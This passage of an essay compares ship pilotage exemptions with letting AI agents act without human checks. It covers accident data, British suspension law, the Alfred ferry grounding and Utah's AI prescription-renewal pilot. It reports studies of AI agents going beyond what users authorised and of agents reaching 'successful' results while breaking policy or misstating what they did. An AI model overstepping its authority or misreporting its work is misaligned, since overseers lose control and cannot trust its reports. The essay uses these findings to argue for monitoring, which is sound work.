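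A good record therefore applies to the combination of model and memory that earned it. If somebody clears the agent's memory, the model keeps its general competence but loses its local knowledge. A new model version that inherits the old notes may use them differently.

### Why a high general score does not settle it

A general benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, is roughly equivalent to the ship's licence. It can show that a model is good at a kind of work, but its result is an average over many settings and can hide large differences between them. An agent that gets 90% of tasks right across a hundred firms might be right nine times out of ten in every firm, or always right in ninety firms and always wrong in the other ten. A firm deciding whether to stop checking payments needs to know how accurate the agent is at that firm, which the overall score doesn't show.

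The best evidence on this comes from programming, because most software projects have maintainers who decide which changes to accept. Satisfying them is a higher standard than passing the project's automated tests, since they also care about the project's own conventions and whether they can maintain the code afterwards.

In 2025 the research organisation METR compared the two standards in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the automated tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing work was ready to merge when people reviewed it by hand. Common problems were thin test coverage, poor formatting and poor code quality. The sample was small and the model is now old.

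Newer models do well enough that a benchmark can use the higher standard throughout. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. Missing local knowledge does not explain all of the shortfall, since a maintainer can also reject a change because it is bad. The score is also not specific to any one project, so a maintainer who wants to know how the model would do on theirs still has to try it there.

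Another METR study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), bears more directly on local knowledge. Becker, Rush and colleagues followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for about five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, although they believed they had been faster. Based on their reports, one likely reason was that the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project. The study measured people working with AI, and its speed result is weak evidence about today's models. The lack of unwritten knowledge is a more lasting problem, because a better model still cannot read what nobody has written down.

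Neither METR study followed an agent through months of work in one place, which would be the real equivalent of a ship master's qualifying trips. A firm can collect that evidence itself from the bookkeeper's corrections.

### Which way the balance tips

PEC holders and AI agents tend to have opposite strengths. Belfast's typical PEC holder knows one ship and one harbour very well but lacks the pilot's range. A leading model has more range than any bookkeeper but may know almost nothing about the firm it is working for. So a port worries mainly about how the officer would handle something unusual, while a firm also has to ask whether the agent knows how the firm normally operates.

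Under compulsory pilotage, even a highly skilled master must take a pilot if they have little local knowledge. I think the same rule is right for agents, and a firm should keep the human check until the agent has proved itself on the firm's own work.

High general competence should still count in an agent's favor. An agent that can read the whole supplier file in a minute may need far fewer supervised payments than a slower learner. That is an argument for combining few required trips with a hard examination, as Sweden does. The firm's examination would have to include cases that its documents do not cover, such as the duplicate invoice.

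A reasonable objection is that plenty of work barely depends on where it is done. An invoice that does not add up is wrong in every firm. Rotterdam seems to accept a similar point by setting easier terms for small coastal ships. The weight given to local knowledge should therefore depend on how much of a given task requires facts that an outsider could not know.

The bookkeeper's corrections can help answer this question. Each time she stops a payment, she could note whether a competent stranger with the same documents would have caught the mistake. If a stranger would have caught nearly all of them, the agent lacks general competence, and a better model may fix that. If most of her corrections depend on things only she knows, a better model will not help much until somebody gives the agent that knowledge.

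## Are exempted ships as safe as piloted ones?

Ursine and Arrow both had accidents with a PEC holder on the bridge, but piloted ships have accidents too, and two cases cannot show whether exempted or piloted ships have more. The widest comparison, across eight European countries, found slightly fewer accidents per voyage on exempted ships. Its Norwegian figures almost certainly contain a mistake, and correcting it removes most of the difference. Norway's official statistics, which are more useful, show that voyages under a PEC had more than twice the accident rate of piloted ones from 2009 to 2013, but a somewhat lower rate in the next three years.

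### The European figures

Artuso and colleagues asked national administrations for data on accidents from 2009 to 2011, and compared the number of accidents with the number of voyages. Eight countries that issue PECs supplied enough data, covering 267 accidents. In these countries, 97% of exempted voyages were exempt because of a PEC.

| Accidents per 1,000 voyages | With a pilot | Exempted |
|---|---|---|
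| Finland | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Norway | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Poland | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Sweden | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ireland | 0.03 | 0 |
| Lithuania | 0.08 | 0 |
| France and Latvia | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Artuso and colleagues concluded that the two groups had similar accident rates and that there was no evidence of PECs harming safety.

A footnote to the comparison mentions voyages for 2011 only, but Artuso and colleagues must have multiplied them by three to match three years of accidents, or by two for Norway, where they used accidents from 2010 and 2011 only. Ireland had 20,530 piloted voyages in 2011, so even one accident divided by that year's voyages would have produced a rate of 0.05. The published rate is 0.03, which fits two accidents in three years of traffic. Dividing three years of accidents by one year of voyages would have made the rates three times too high, but the ratio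 between the two groups would have stayed the same.

The same arithmetic shows that Norway's piloted rate is wrong. The published rate of 0.59 implies 53 accidents over the two years, but Statistics Norway's *Ship accidents on sailings with required pilotage, by pilotage fulfilment* gives 53 as the total for all voyages under the pilotage duty. Only 15 of those ships had a pilot on board, and the other 38 had a PEC holder. Artuso and colleagues seem to have counted the 38 PEC accidents in both columns. (They also report only 52 accidents to exempted ships in the whole survey, whereas the rates in the table imply about 87.) The correct piloted rate for Norway is about 0.17, less than half the rate for exempted ships.

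The averages are total accidents divided by total voyages, so they depend heavily on the countries with the most traffic. Correcting Norway's data lowers the piloted average to about 0.19, almost the same as the 0.18 for exempted ships. But France, which accounts for more than a third of the piloted voyages, is counted as having no accidents. Artuso and colleagues say that France and Latvia either had no accidents or had no national data. Without those two countries, the averages are about 0.33 with a pilot and 0.24 without, and exempted ships look safer again.

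Countries also differ in what they record as an accident. Belgium reported 45 to 75 a year, by far the most in the survey, but the comparison of rates omits both Belgium and Denmark. *Risikoreduserende effekt av sjøsikkerhetstiltak* (Johnsrud and Karlsen, 2023), a review of safety measures for the Norwegian Coastal Administration, cites a Korean rate of one accident per 25,000 piloted voyages. The Polish rate is about twenty times higher. Polish pilots are unlikely to be twenty times worse, so most of that gap probably comes from how the two countries count accidents.

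### Norway's own record

Comparing the two groups within one country avoids much of this problem. The table below combines Statistics Norway's accident counts with its voyage counts from *Fewer voyages with pilot on board* and the 2012 tables on *The Norwegian Coastal Administration*.

| Norway | Accidents with a pilot | Per 1,000 voyages | Accidents with a PEC holder | Per 1,000 voyages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
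| 2009–2013 | 35 | 0.16 | 97 | 0.39 |
| 2014–2016 | 22 | 0.18 | 25 | 0.12 |

The gap in the first period is too large to plausibly be due to chance. DNV GL's *Sjøsikkerhetsanalysen 2014*, a safety analysis by a ship classification society, found a similar gap for the most relevant accidents. Between 2008 and 2013 there were 105 groundings and collisions with a PEC holder and 36 with a pilot, and the rate per voyage was 2.7 times higher under a PEC.

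The order reversed in 2014 to 2016, when PEC holders had the lower accident rate. Statistics Norway counted only 47 accidents in the two groups together, so chance could explain the difference. It is harder to explain why the PEC holders' rate fell by more than two-thirds while the piloted rate barely changed. Electronic charts probably helped. Johnsrud and Karlsen, who take 2012 as the year the charts were introduced, estimate that they reduce groundings by 30% to 40%. But that effect is too small to explain the whole fall, and piloted ships use electronic charts too.

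Rates per voyage can also mislead because, as DNV GL pointed out, one group may sail further on each voyage than the other, which gives its ships more opportunity to run aground. Differences in reporting could also distort the comparison if one group contained more foreign ships, because DNV GL found signs that foreign ships in Norwegian waters report a far smaller share of their accidents than Norwegian ships do.

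A newer analysis by Kystverket, the Norwegian Coastal Administration, addresses the distance problem by comparing how far cargo ships sailed for each grounding. It included offshore and work vessels but left out passenger ships, including the ferries that make up much of the PEC traffic elsewhere. Over the same distance, piloted ships had 21% fewer groundings than ships with a PEC holder. Kystverket runs the pilot service and issues the certificates, so it has no obvious reason to favour either.

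Johnsrud and Karlsen considered this the most credible estimate available, and it is probably the best single answer. It suggests that pilots are somewhat safer than PEC holders, though by much less than the older count per voyage implied. The ships compared may still differ in size, route and weather as well as in who guides them.

### What pilots, ports and shipowners think

Artuso and colleagues also asked people in the industry whether PECs affect safety. Just over 60% of the pilots who responded thought PECs reduced safety, 23% thought they improved it, and 15% saw no effect. Among port authorities, 59% saw no effect and just under a quarter saw a negative one. Shipping companies viewed PECs favourably, arguing that masters get one only after gaining experience and know the limits of their own ships.

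Pilots and shipowners largely answered in line with their financial interests. Ports have mixed interests, because they want traffic but have to deal with the results of an accident. The sample was small, with 36 pilots and 34 ports. The survey gave each country equal weight, so the one pilot who replied from Croatia counted as much as all twenty from France.

The European Maritime Pilots' Association said that pilots and PEC holders should be equally safe if the authorities monitor the holders efficiently. This deserves some weight because it goes against the interests of the association's members. The international pilots' association, however, saw no safety benefit in PECs and thought the debate was about how much extra risk to accept to save shipowners money.

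Most governments expected no major difference in safety, but those around the Mediterranean were more reluctant to accept pilotage exemption certificates (PECs). Spain called them "a crack in the chain of port safety and security", and Greece opposed them altogether. Norway regarded its scheme as a great improvement on having no PECs.

To support its opinion, Belfast said it had seen only two major incidents involving PEC holders in more than ten years. PEC holders made about 6,500 voyages there in 2011 alone. That is a good record, but Belfast gave no figure for its piloted ships, so we can't tell whether pilots did better.

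The Irish port of Shannon thought a well-managed exemption scheme should have little effect on safety, but it raised an objection that accident rates do not address. It said that without a pilot on board, the port "loses all 'visibility'" of conditions on the ship, such as a tired master or poor repair. A pilot can see both, and the port may have no other way to learn about them.

Waterford, another Irish port, believed this was already a problem. It said PEC holders often slept too little during winter passages and had poor support from the rest of the bridge team. It wanted them to take a pilot after returning from leave, in bad weather, and from time to time in any case.

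Johnsrud and Karlsen's account of why pilots help supports part of this. A pilot knows the waters and is also an extra person on the bridge with only one job, while a PEC holder has several. Arrow's PEC holder, for example, had nobody to share the work with.

### Why equal rates would not show that pilots are unnecessary

Even if exempted and piloted ships had equal accident rates, the rates would describe different ships in different conditions. Exempted ships have experienced officers on familiar passages, while pilots take first-time visitors and ships that are difficult to handle. In ports such as Belgium's, which suspend exemptions in bad weather, pilots also take the passages made in the worst conditions.

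The authority exempts masters partly because they are unlikely to have an accident, so exempted ships should have fewer accidents even if pilots make no difference. Sweden may be an example of this selection effect. It had the widest gap in favour of exempted ships, and ferries made most of its exempted voyages. A ferry on a daily route would probably have a low accident rate with or without a pilot.

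If pilots take the harder passages and still have the same accident rate as PEC holders on the easier ones, pilots may well be preventing many accidents.

To measure how much pilots help unexamined masters, a port would need to know how those masters do without a pilot. In the studies of this kind that Johnsrud and Karlsen reviewed, estimates of how much pilots reduce groundings ranged from 10% to 98%, with most around 40% to 60%. The highest came from a thesis on the waters around Istanbul, in which ships under 150 metres with a pilot had an accident rate 59 times lower than those without. Johnsrud and Karlsen could not check the thesis's data. They rejected another study partly because its Danish figures included only 67 voyages without a pilot, compared with 1,743 with one.

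Kystverket's own estimate is lower, at 29% fewer groundings with pilots and 11% fewer with PECs, compared with ships that neither scheme covers. Selection could also bias all these estimates, since cautious masters may be more likely to take a pilot when they have the choice. Still, the estimates suggest that a pilot matters more to a ship without a PEC holder than to a ship with one.

A firm could make the same mistake with its invoice agent. Suppose the agent, left alone, gets 1 payment in 1,000 wrong for regular suppliers and 20 in 1,000 wrong for new ones, and the bookkeeper catches 19 of every 20 mistakes in the payments she checks. The firm exempts payments to regular suppliers and keeps the check for new ones, so 1 payment in 1,000 now goes out wrong in each group. A manager might see the equal rates, decide the check is useless and remove it. The error rate for new suppliers would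 then rise to 20 in 1,000.

The firm can avoid this by counting how many payments the bookkeeper stops. In the example, she stops 19 of every 1,000 payments to new suppliers, which directly measures the value of the check. Ports rarely have such a figure. Accident records leave out the groundings that pilots prevented, and Artuso and colleagues could not determine the pilot's role in 362 of the 384 accidents that happened with a pilot aboard.

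In another way the firm is worse off than a port, because a wrong payment is harder to notice than a ship on a sandbank. The mistake may go unnoticed until a supplier complains, if one ever does. When the bookkeeper stops checking payments to regular suppliers, the firm no longer sees them, much as Shannon no longer sees when a master is tired. The recorded error rate may then fall simply because nobody is finding the errors. Before the firm treats a low rate as evidence that the exemption is safe, someone needs to check a random sample of the exempted payments as carefully as the bookkeeper used to.

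## How are exemptions kept, monitored and withdrawn?

A master who qualified for a PEC ten years ago may have grown careless since then, or may rarely have visited the port. Ports therefore set an expiry date on the certificate and ask the holder to keep making the passage. Some also send a pilot to watch the holder again every few years, and most can withdraw a certificate early. Orkney had all of these rules in July 2022, when an exempted master who had made some 20,000 crossings ran a passenger ferry onto an island.

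### Expiry and renewal

In the 2012 survey by Artuso and colleagues, most certificates lasted either one year or five:

| Length of certificate (2012) | Countries |
|---|---|
| One year | UK, Ireland, Belgium, Germany, Poland, Lithuania, Latvia, Spain, Portugal |
| Two years | France, Croatia |
| Three years | Sweden, Norway, Netherlands (one category) |
| Five years | Finland, Estonia, Denmark, Malta, Bulgaria |

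Part I of the Pilotage Act 1987 sets the one-year limit in the UK. A harbour authority can renew a certificate only if it is still satisfied with the holder's skill, experience and local knowledge. It must give written reasons before refusing a renewal, as it must for a first application.

Because certificates expire, holders must come back with evidence or lose the exemption. If certificates ran for ever, an authority would have to build a case against any holder it had doubts about.

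Most of that evidence was a count of recent trips, and the number required varied as widely as it did for new applicants. Belgium required 24 trips in each direction every year, while Malta required 24 manoeuvres in five years. Sweden required only one passage each way in the previous twelve months. A Bulgarian certificate lapsed if the holder spent more than three months away from the ship.

Countries also differed in how they treated holders who missed a requirement. In Denmark, they could regain the certificate by showing that they had met the requirement for the preceding year. In Norway, an officer who merely sent in the renewal form late had to take a new test.

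A trip count shows that the holder still makes the passage, but not how well. Some authorities therefore tested holders again. Finland required a written test and a simulator test at each renewal, and on the Forth, in Scotland, holders made assessment trips with a pilot every four years. France renewed certificates without an examination. Lithuania did too, if the holder had gone a year without an accident or a critical remark from a pilot or the port's traffic controllers.

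Trip counts would matter less for an AI agent, because it does not lose skill through lack of practice. The end date would be more useful, because a firm that had to renew its invoice agent's exemption every year would have to review the agent's work each time, even if nobody had complained.

### Suspension and revocation in British law

Sometimes an authority cannot wait for the renewal date. Section 8A of the Pilotage Act, which Parliament added in 2013, lets a harbour authority suspend or revoke a PEC by written notice in four cases:

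1. An event has left the authority no longer satisfied with the holder's skill, experience or local knowledge.
2. The authority thinks the holder gave it false information about those abilities.
3. The authority thinks the holder committed professional misconduct while piloting a ship.
4. The ship told the port that it would rely on the holder's PEC, but somebody with neither a PEC nor a pilot's authorisation did the piloting.

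An accident is a ground for withdrawal only if it changes the authority's view of the holder's ability or reveals misconduct. Sweden and Portugal were stricter in 2012. Sweden withdrew a certificate automatically if the holder was in an accident at sea, and Portugal could withdraw one even if the holder was only indirectly involved.

The problem in the fourth case is that a port exempts one person but cannot easily see who is steering. A firm could likewise exempt one agent and later discover that the agent has been passing payments to a second agent that nobody examined.

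The first case may leave a gap because it requires "an event". A collision or a failed assessment is clearly an event, but a bad habit of many years may not be. Annual renewal covers this gap, since an authority that is no longer satisfied can refuse to renew even without an event.

Section 8B of the Pilotage Act limits a suspension to 28 days. If the authority is considering revocation, it can extend the suspension once, for up to another 28 days. Before it revokes the certificate, it must send the holder a written warning with its reasons and give them a reasonable opportunity to respond. The grounds for revocation can differ from the grounds for suspension. The authority can choose to compensate anyone who loses money as a result.

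The main change in 2013 was that ports could suspend a certificate faster. The Pilotage Act originally required notice, reasons and a chance to respond before a suspension as well as before a revocation. The Marine Navigation Act 2013 made the change, and its official notes give the example of someone under the influence of alcohol, whose certificate a port could not suspend immediately under the old law.

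### Why both speed and fair process matter

A port should act quickly because an exempted ship will probably be back soon. If a ferry makes six crossings a day, a port that waited a week for the master's reply would take the same risk 42 times.

Fair process matters partly because the holder's job may depend on the certificate and because the first account of an incident may be wrong. A duty to give reasons also makes it harder for an authority to withdraw certificates just to sell more pilotage.

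The Act allows quick suspension on little proof, but for no more than 56 days. Revocation has no end date, so the holder gets a hearing first.

A hearing of some kind would be useful even though an agent has no livelihood to protect and a firm can stop it in seconds, because the obvious explanation for an error may be wrong. If the invoice agent pays a closed account, the cause may be a supplier file that the bookkeeper forgot to update. The firm should restore the human check at once, then find out what happened before deciding whether to end the exemption permanently.

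### Alfred at Swona Island, 2022

The ferry Alfred carried passengers and vehicles across the Pentland Firth, between the Scottish mainland and Orkney, three times a day in each direction. MAIB's report on Alfred (2024) reconstructs the ferry's accident on 5 July 2022.

The master had worked for the owner, Pentland Ferries, for over 20 years and had made an estimated 20,000 crossings without a serious incident. He had held a PEC for the Orkney harbours since 2004 and had passed his latest reassessment in 2019, with a pilot watching.

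It was his first day back after three weeks of leave. He had gone to bed at about 22:30, got up at about 03:30 and driven for an hour to join the ship. The legal minimum hours of rest do not cover time on leave, so they did not stop him from starting work after so little sleep. At 13:26 he left the mainland for the second time that day, with 84 passengers and 13 crew on board.

The sea was calm and the bridge was warm and sunny. The master navigated by eye, passing 100 to 300 metres from the island of Stroma and then about 250 metres from Swona. This was neither the planned route nor the most direct one. MAIB thinks he probably wanted to show the passengers the scenery.

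Shortly before 14:00, he turned the rudder 6 degrees to port and the ferry began to swing towards Swona. He then almost certainly fell asleep for about 70 seconds. He woke with a shout, turned the rudder hard to starboard and put the engines full astern, but Alfred hit the rocks at about 13 knots. The impact threw people to the deck and injured 41 of the 97 on board, ten of them seriously. It also damaged 35 of the 37 vehicles.

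Several safeguards could have helped, but the crew was not using them:

- The company's manual required a seaman on the bridge as lookout whenever the ship was at sea. In daylight and good visibility, the crew usually gave that seaman maintenance work on deck. The chief engineer was on the bridge, but he sat behind the master and watched the machinery.
- The electronic chart could warn of danger, but the ship's masters had not entered any no-go areas or limits on how far the ship could stray from its route. On the day, the screen did not even show the planned route.
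- The bridge had an alarm that sounds if the officer on watch stops responding. The crew rarely switched it on. It would probably not have helped in this case, because it asks for a response only every three or six minutes.

The Irish port of Waterford, which wanted holders of pilotage exemption certificates (PECs) to take a pilot after returning from leave, had proposed a rule that would have put a second navigator on board Alfred that afternoon.

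Alfred needed about 400 metres to stop and about 280 metres to turn round, so at 250 metres from the shore even a master who was wide awake might have been unable to avoid the island after a steering failure. The harbour authority had drawn a guard zone of about 1,000 metres around Swona. If Alfred had turned directly towards the island from the edge of that zone at its passage speed of 15 knots, it would have covered about 540 metres in the 70 seconds before the master woke. That would have left about 460 metres, just enough to stop.

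### What Orkney's checks missed

To get his PEC, the master had to complete 12 inbound and 12 outbound trips under supervision and pass a practical assessment by a pilot. To keep it, he had to make at least six trips each way every year and pass another practical assessment every five years. He met all these requirements.

Alfred's master would meet the yearly minimum in two working days on the ship's timetable, so meeting it could not have revealed anything about him. The five-year reassessment was more demanding, but the assessor judged only the passage they observed. MAIB found that Orkney's process did not include a check of the holder's passage plan or the tracks of their earlier voyages.

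Those tracks would have shown that Alfred's masters did not follow the declared plans, as MAIB found when it looked at samples from June 2021 and June 2022. MAIB also found that this master regularly passed closer to Swona than the master who worked the opposite shifts. Both men had the same ship, route and tides, so those could not explain the difference.

The harbour authority's traffic system alerted an operator whenever a ship entered the guard zone or was heading into it, and Alfred routinely set off the alert on these crossings. The operators knew this, regarded the ferry as low risk and did not call it on earlier crossings or on 5 July. The zones were not marked on navigational charts, so the master may never have known about them. MAIB thinks a call could have made him aware of the risk and possibly prevented the accident.

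An alert that sounds on so many ordinary crossings soon stops being a useful warning. If the authority considered 1,000 metres the safe distance, its operators should have called the ferry until the master changed his route. If it thought a regular ferry could safely go closer, it should have set a shorter distance for that ferry and enforced it.

Other inspectors missed the problem too. The company's auditor examined Alfred while in service, but worked from a checklist that did not cover navigation. Surveyors from the Maritime and Coastguard Agency inspected the ship in port, where they could not see how the master used the bridge. In *Alfred report published* (2024), MAIB's statement on the accident, the chief inspector urged managers to ask themselves whether they know that their crews follow the procedures.

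After the accident, Orkney's harbourmaster suspended the master's PEC. The authority then began to audit ferry movements every month and required ferry companies to use pilotage plans that it had approved. These changes address the gap much more directly than the new written rules for PEC holders do. Under the new *Pilotage Directions* (Orkney Islands Council, 2023), the five-year reassessment is still one trip in and one trip out with a pilot, with no review of past tracks. The council had already ordered the revision in October 2020, well before the accident, according to the report that accompanied the directions.

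The directions may even discourage holders from reporting near misses. A PEC holder must report any close-quarters situation, meaning that the ship came dangerously near another ship or an object, as well as any collision or grounding. After an incident, the authority suspends the holder's certificate until the investigation is complete, and two suspensions lead to automatic revocation. Read literally, an officer who honestly reported two near misses could lose the certificate, while one who kept quiet would keep it. (The Pilotage Act would still require a warning and a chance to respond before any revocation, and it would not allow a suspension to run beyond 56 days, however long the investigation took.)

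### Outcomes and margins

Before 5 July 2022, the master's record covered only whether each crossing ended safely. A crossing 250 metres from the rocks counted the same as one that stayed a kilometre away, so even 20,000 safe arrivals could not show how close the ferry had come to an accident.

A record of safety margins would have shown this. It would include how far the ferry kept from the shore, whether a lookout was on the bridge, and how often the ferry set off the guard-zone alert. These measures can get worse while there are still no accidents, which gives the authority a chance to act before anyone is hurt.

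A long run of good outcomes may also shrink safety margins. MAIB thinks the master's experience on the route had probably desensitised him to the risk of passing so close. The traffic operators seem to have reasoned similarly, since they had seen the ferry enter the zone many times without incident.

A weakness of margin data is that somebody has to decide in advance how close is too close. The *Admiralty Manual of Navigation* advises ships to stay 1.5 to 2 nautical miles from a steep coast like Swona's, but MAIB accepted that this might not be appropriate in the Pentland Firth. A limit that is far too strict produces constant alerts, which people learn to ignore.

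AI benchmarks can hide the same problem. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models from 2025 on a test of airline and retail customer service. The standard score depends on whether the agent reached the right result. Cao and colleagues also checked whether it had followed the company's policy, told the customer the truth about that policy, reported data accurately and done what it claimed, among other things. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the type of task, involved at least one violation. No model completed more than 24% of the tasks properly on all four attempts.

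The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-5, one of the models tested, did most of the judging, and because Cao and colleagues found flaws in the benchmark. But the gap is large, and they confirmed the pattern by reading 131 cases themselves.

### Margin data for an agent

For the invoice agent, an outcome record would list the payments that went to the wrong place or for the wrong amount. A margin record would contain at least four other kinds of data:

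| Margin data | On a ship | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Passing too close to the rocks | A duplicate payment that the bank happens to reject |
| Attempts outside scope | Entering a guard zone | Trying to pay a supplier that the exemption does not cover |
| Corrected drafts | A pilot correcting the course on a qualifying trip | A payment that the bookkeeper changes or refuses |
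| Skipped safeguards | Sailing without a lookout | Paying without matching the invoice to an order |

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on how to report AI incidents, describes near misses as events that could have caused harm but did not. The duplicate payment belongs in the record even though the firm lost nothing, because the agent made the mistake and only the bank prevented the loss. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations also record recoveries and workarounds, and give staff an easy and protected way to report them. Without that protection, staff could face the same choice as Orkney's PEC holders, between reporting honestly and keeping an exemption they rely on.

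The firm should log an agent's attempts to act outside its scope, even when the software blocks them. A blocked payment to an unapproved supplier does no damage, but it shows what the agent would do with wider access. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a study of real incidents, 44 of the 72 incidents that caused harm came from an agent acting on the wrong target or using authority that nobody had checked.

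How the firm tests for such attempts affects what it finds. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often programming agents took actions the user had not authorised while doing harmless tasks. Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the instructions spelled out what was allowed, but it overstepped 17.1% of the time when the researchers removed that statement from the same tasks. A firm that tests its agent only with perfectly clear instructions may therefore get a clean record that will not last in ordinary work, where instructions leave a lot out.

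A simple count of attempts would also treat trivial and dangerous oversteps alike. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) avoids this by scoring separately how far the agent went beyond what the user had authorised and how serious the unauthorised actions were, including whether anyone could reverse them. Reading a payroll file and emailing it to a supplier might both be well outside the invoice agent's authority, but only the email would be irreversible.

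While the bookkeeper still checks every payment, her corrections are probably the best evidence the firm has. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, proposes a human intervention rate, which is the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to step in. This rate counts approvals as well as corrections and reversals, so if the bookkeeper approved 970 payments in a month and corrected the other 30, it would be 100%. The firm needs the rate of corrections alone, which would be 3%.

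Suppose that figure had been 1% the month before. Because she caught every mistake, the outcome record would show no wrong payments in either month, but the margin record would show that the agent had become three times as likely to need correcting. That is a good reason to postpone an exemption. Once the firm grants the exemption, she sees only the payments in the random sample, so the firm has to calculate the rate from those.

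Detecting **skipped safeguards** requires a log of how the agent reached its result. An agent can pay the right amount by luck without checking the order, and the payment alone will not show that it skipped the check. The log should come from the accounting and banking systems, because the agent's own description of its work may be wrong. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* does not accept such descriptions as evidence. It also failed to reproduce 12 cases, mostly because the incident reports left out what had led the agent to the harmful step.

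Collecting all this is of little use unless someone has to read it. Orkney already had the guard-zone alerts and a system that could replay the ferry's track, but no one had the job of comparing them with the master's PEC. A firm could assign this review to someone other than the manager who benefits from faster payments, and decide in advance which results would restore the bookkeeper's check.

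## Which AI systems have already been released from human checks on the strength of a record?

Driverless cars are the clearest case. California lets a company remove the safety driver from its cars after testing them with one, and by September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles across the US with nobody at the wheel. Utah has a similar plan for an AI system that renews prescriptions, but in August 2026, seven months after the service started, a doctor still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Programmers let coding agents act without approval every day, mostly without any test. Norway allows autonomous ships to be exempted from pilotage, but no shipowner had applied by the end of 2025.

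| Case | Who grants the release | Record required | What it covers | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription renewals, Utah | The state's AI office, with the licensing division | 250 prescriptions in a group of drugs, then state approval | Renewals of about 190 listed drugs | The AI office, at any time |
| Driverless cars, California | Two state agencies | Testing at each earlier stage | Approved areas and driving conditions | The same agencies |
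| Coding agents | The user or employer | None | Whatever the settings allow | The user or employer, at any time |

### What Utah waived

The Utah pilot resembles a PEC because a public authority wrote down in advance how much supervised work the system must do before the supervision relaxes.

In Utah, a licensed clinician normally has to authorise a prescription renewal. In 2024 the state legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily relax state rules for a single company. In October 2025 this office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant. The partnership became public in January 2026, when the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first state-approved programme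 of its kind in the country.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's system authorise renewals for Utah residents for twelve months. As long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement, the Division will not take action against it for unlicensed practice.

The Division also gave up its power to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, if the doctor relied on the AI and did not deal directly with the patient. This gives the doctor one less reason to check the renewal closely. It is also hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians as "untouched".

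Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service originally disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. The office now says in its published answers that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

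Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law technically does not let AI programs handle prescriptions either, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The release therefore depends partly on the agency not enforcing federal law.

Either Utah or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. A British harbour authority must give a PEC holder reasons and a hearing before revoking the certificate. Doctronic has no such protection, so Utah can more easily stop a system it has begun to doubt.

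### Which prescriptions the system can renew

A patient first proves their identity through an outside verification service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database of drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.

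If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it must pass the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist who has doubts can send the renewal back to a doctor.

The system can renew prescriptions only for drugs on a fixed list, and it cannot start a treatment or change a dose. The list originally had 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the state's memorandum, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

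That last exclusion seems less strict than its wording suggests. The same memorandum proposed that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. It also proposed regular doctor's visits and up-to-date laboratory results for patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots. All four drugs were on the list. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug.

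### 250 patients or 250 prescriptions?

The agreement relaxes the doctor's check in three phases:

| Phase, as signed | Which patients | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Published accounts disagree about the first phase. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives it as 250 patients, while JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* gives it as 250 renewals in each class of drug. The signed agreement settles the original rule, which was 250 patients. The state later amended it, so that each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, once the system has handled 250 prescriptions in that group. (The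 state describes the old rule as 250 prescriptions in total, which is slightly different, because one patient may renew several drugs.)

The amendment makes the record much more specific. Under the original rule, a system that had mostly renewed blood-pressure tablets could have earned release for antidepressants too. The harbour authority at Hull created the same problem when it added ships to a PEC without testing the holder on them.

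The groups may still be broad. The original list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a prescription blood thinner for which the state wants extra bleeding checks. If the new groups follow those classes, 250 renewals mostly for aspirin would count towards releasing apixaban renewals from human checks. A run of 250 renewals is also too short to reveal rare errors, however the state counts them.

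Even after Doctronic reaches 250, the state must approve the move to phase two. The signed agreement lists several measures for the state to consider, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them, so Doctronic and the public cannot know in advance what result would be good enough. One measure, the share of requests that the AI approves without changes, is an odd measure of safety because a careless system could score very well on it.

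### The evidence Doctronic brought

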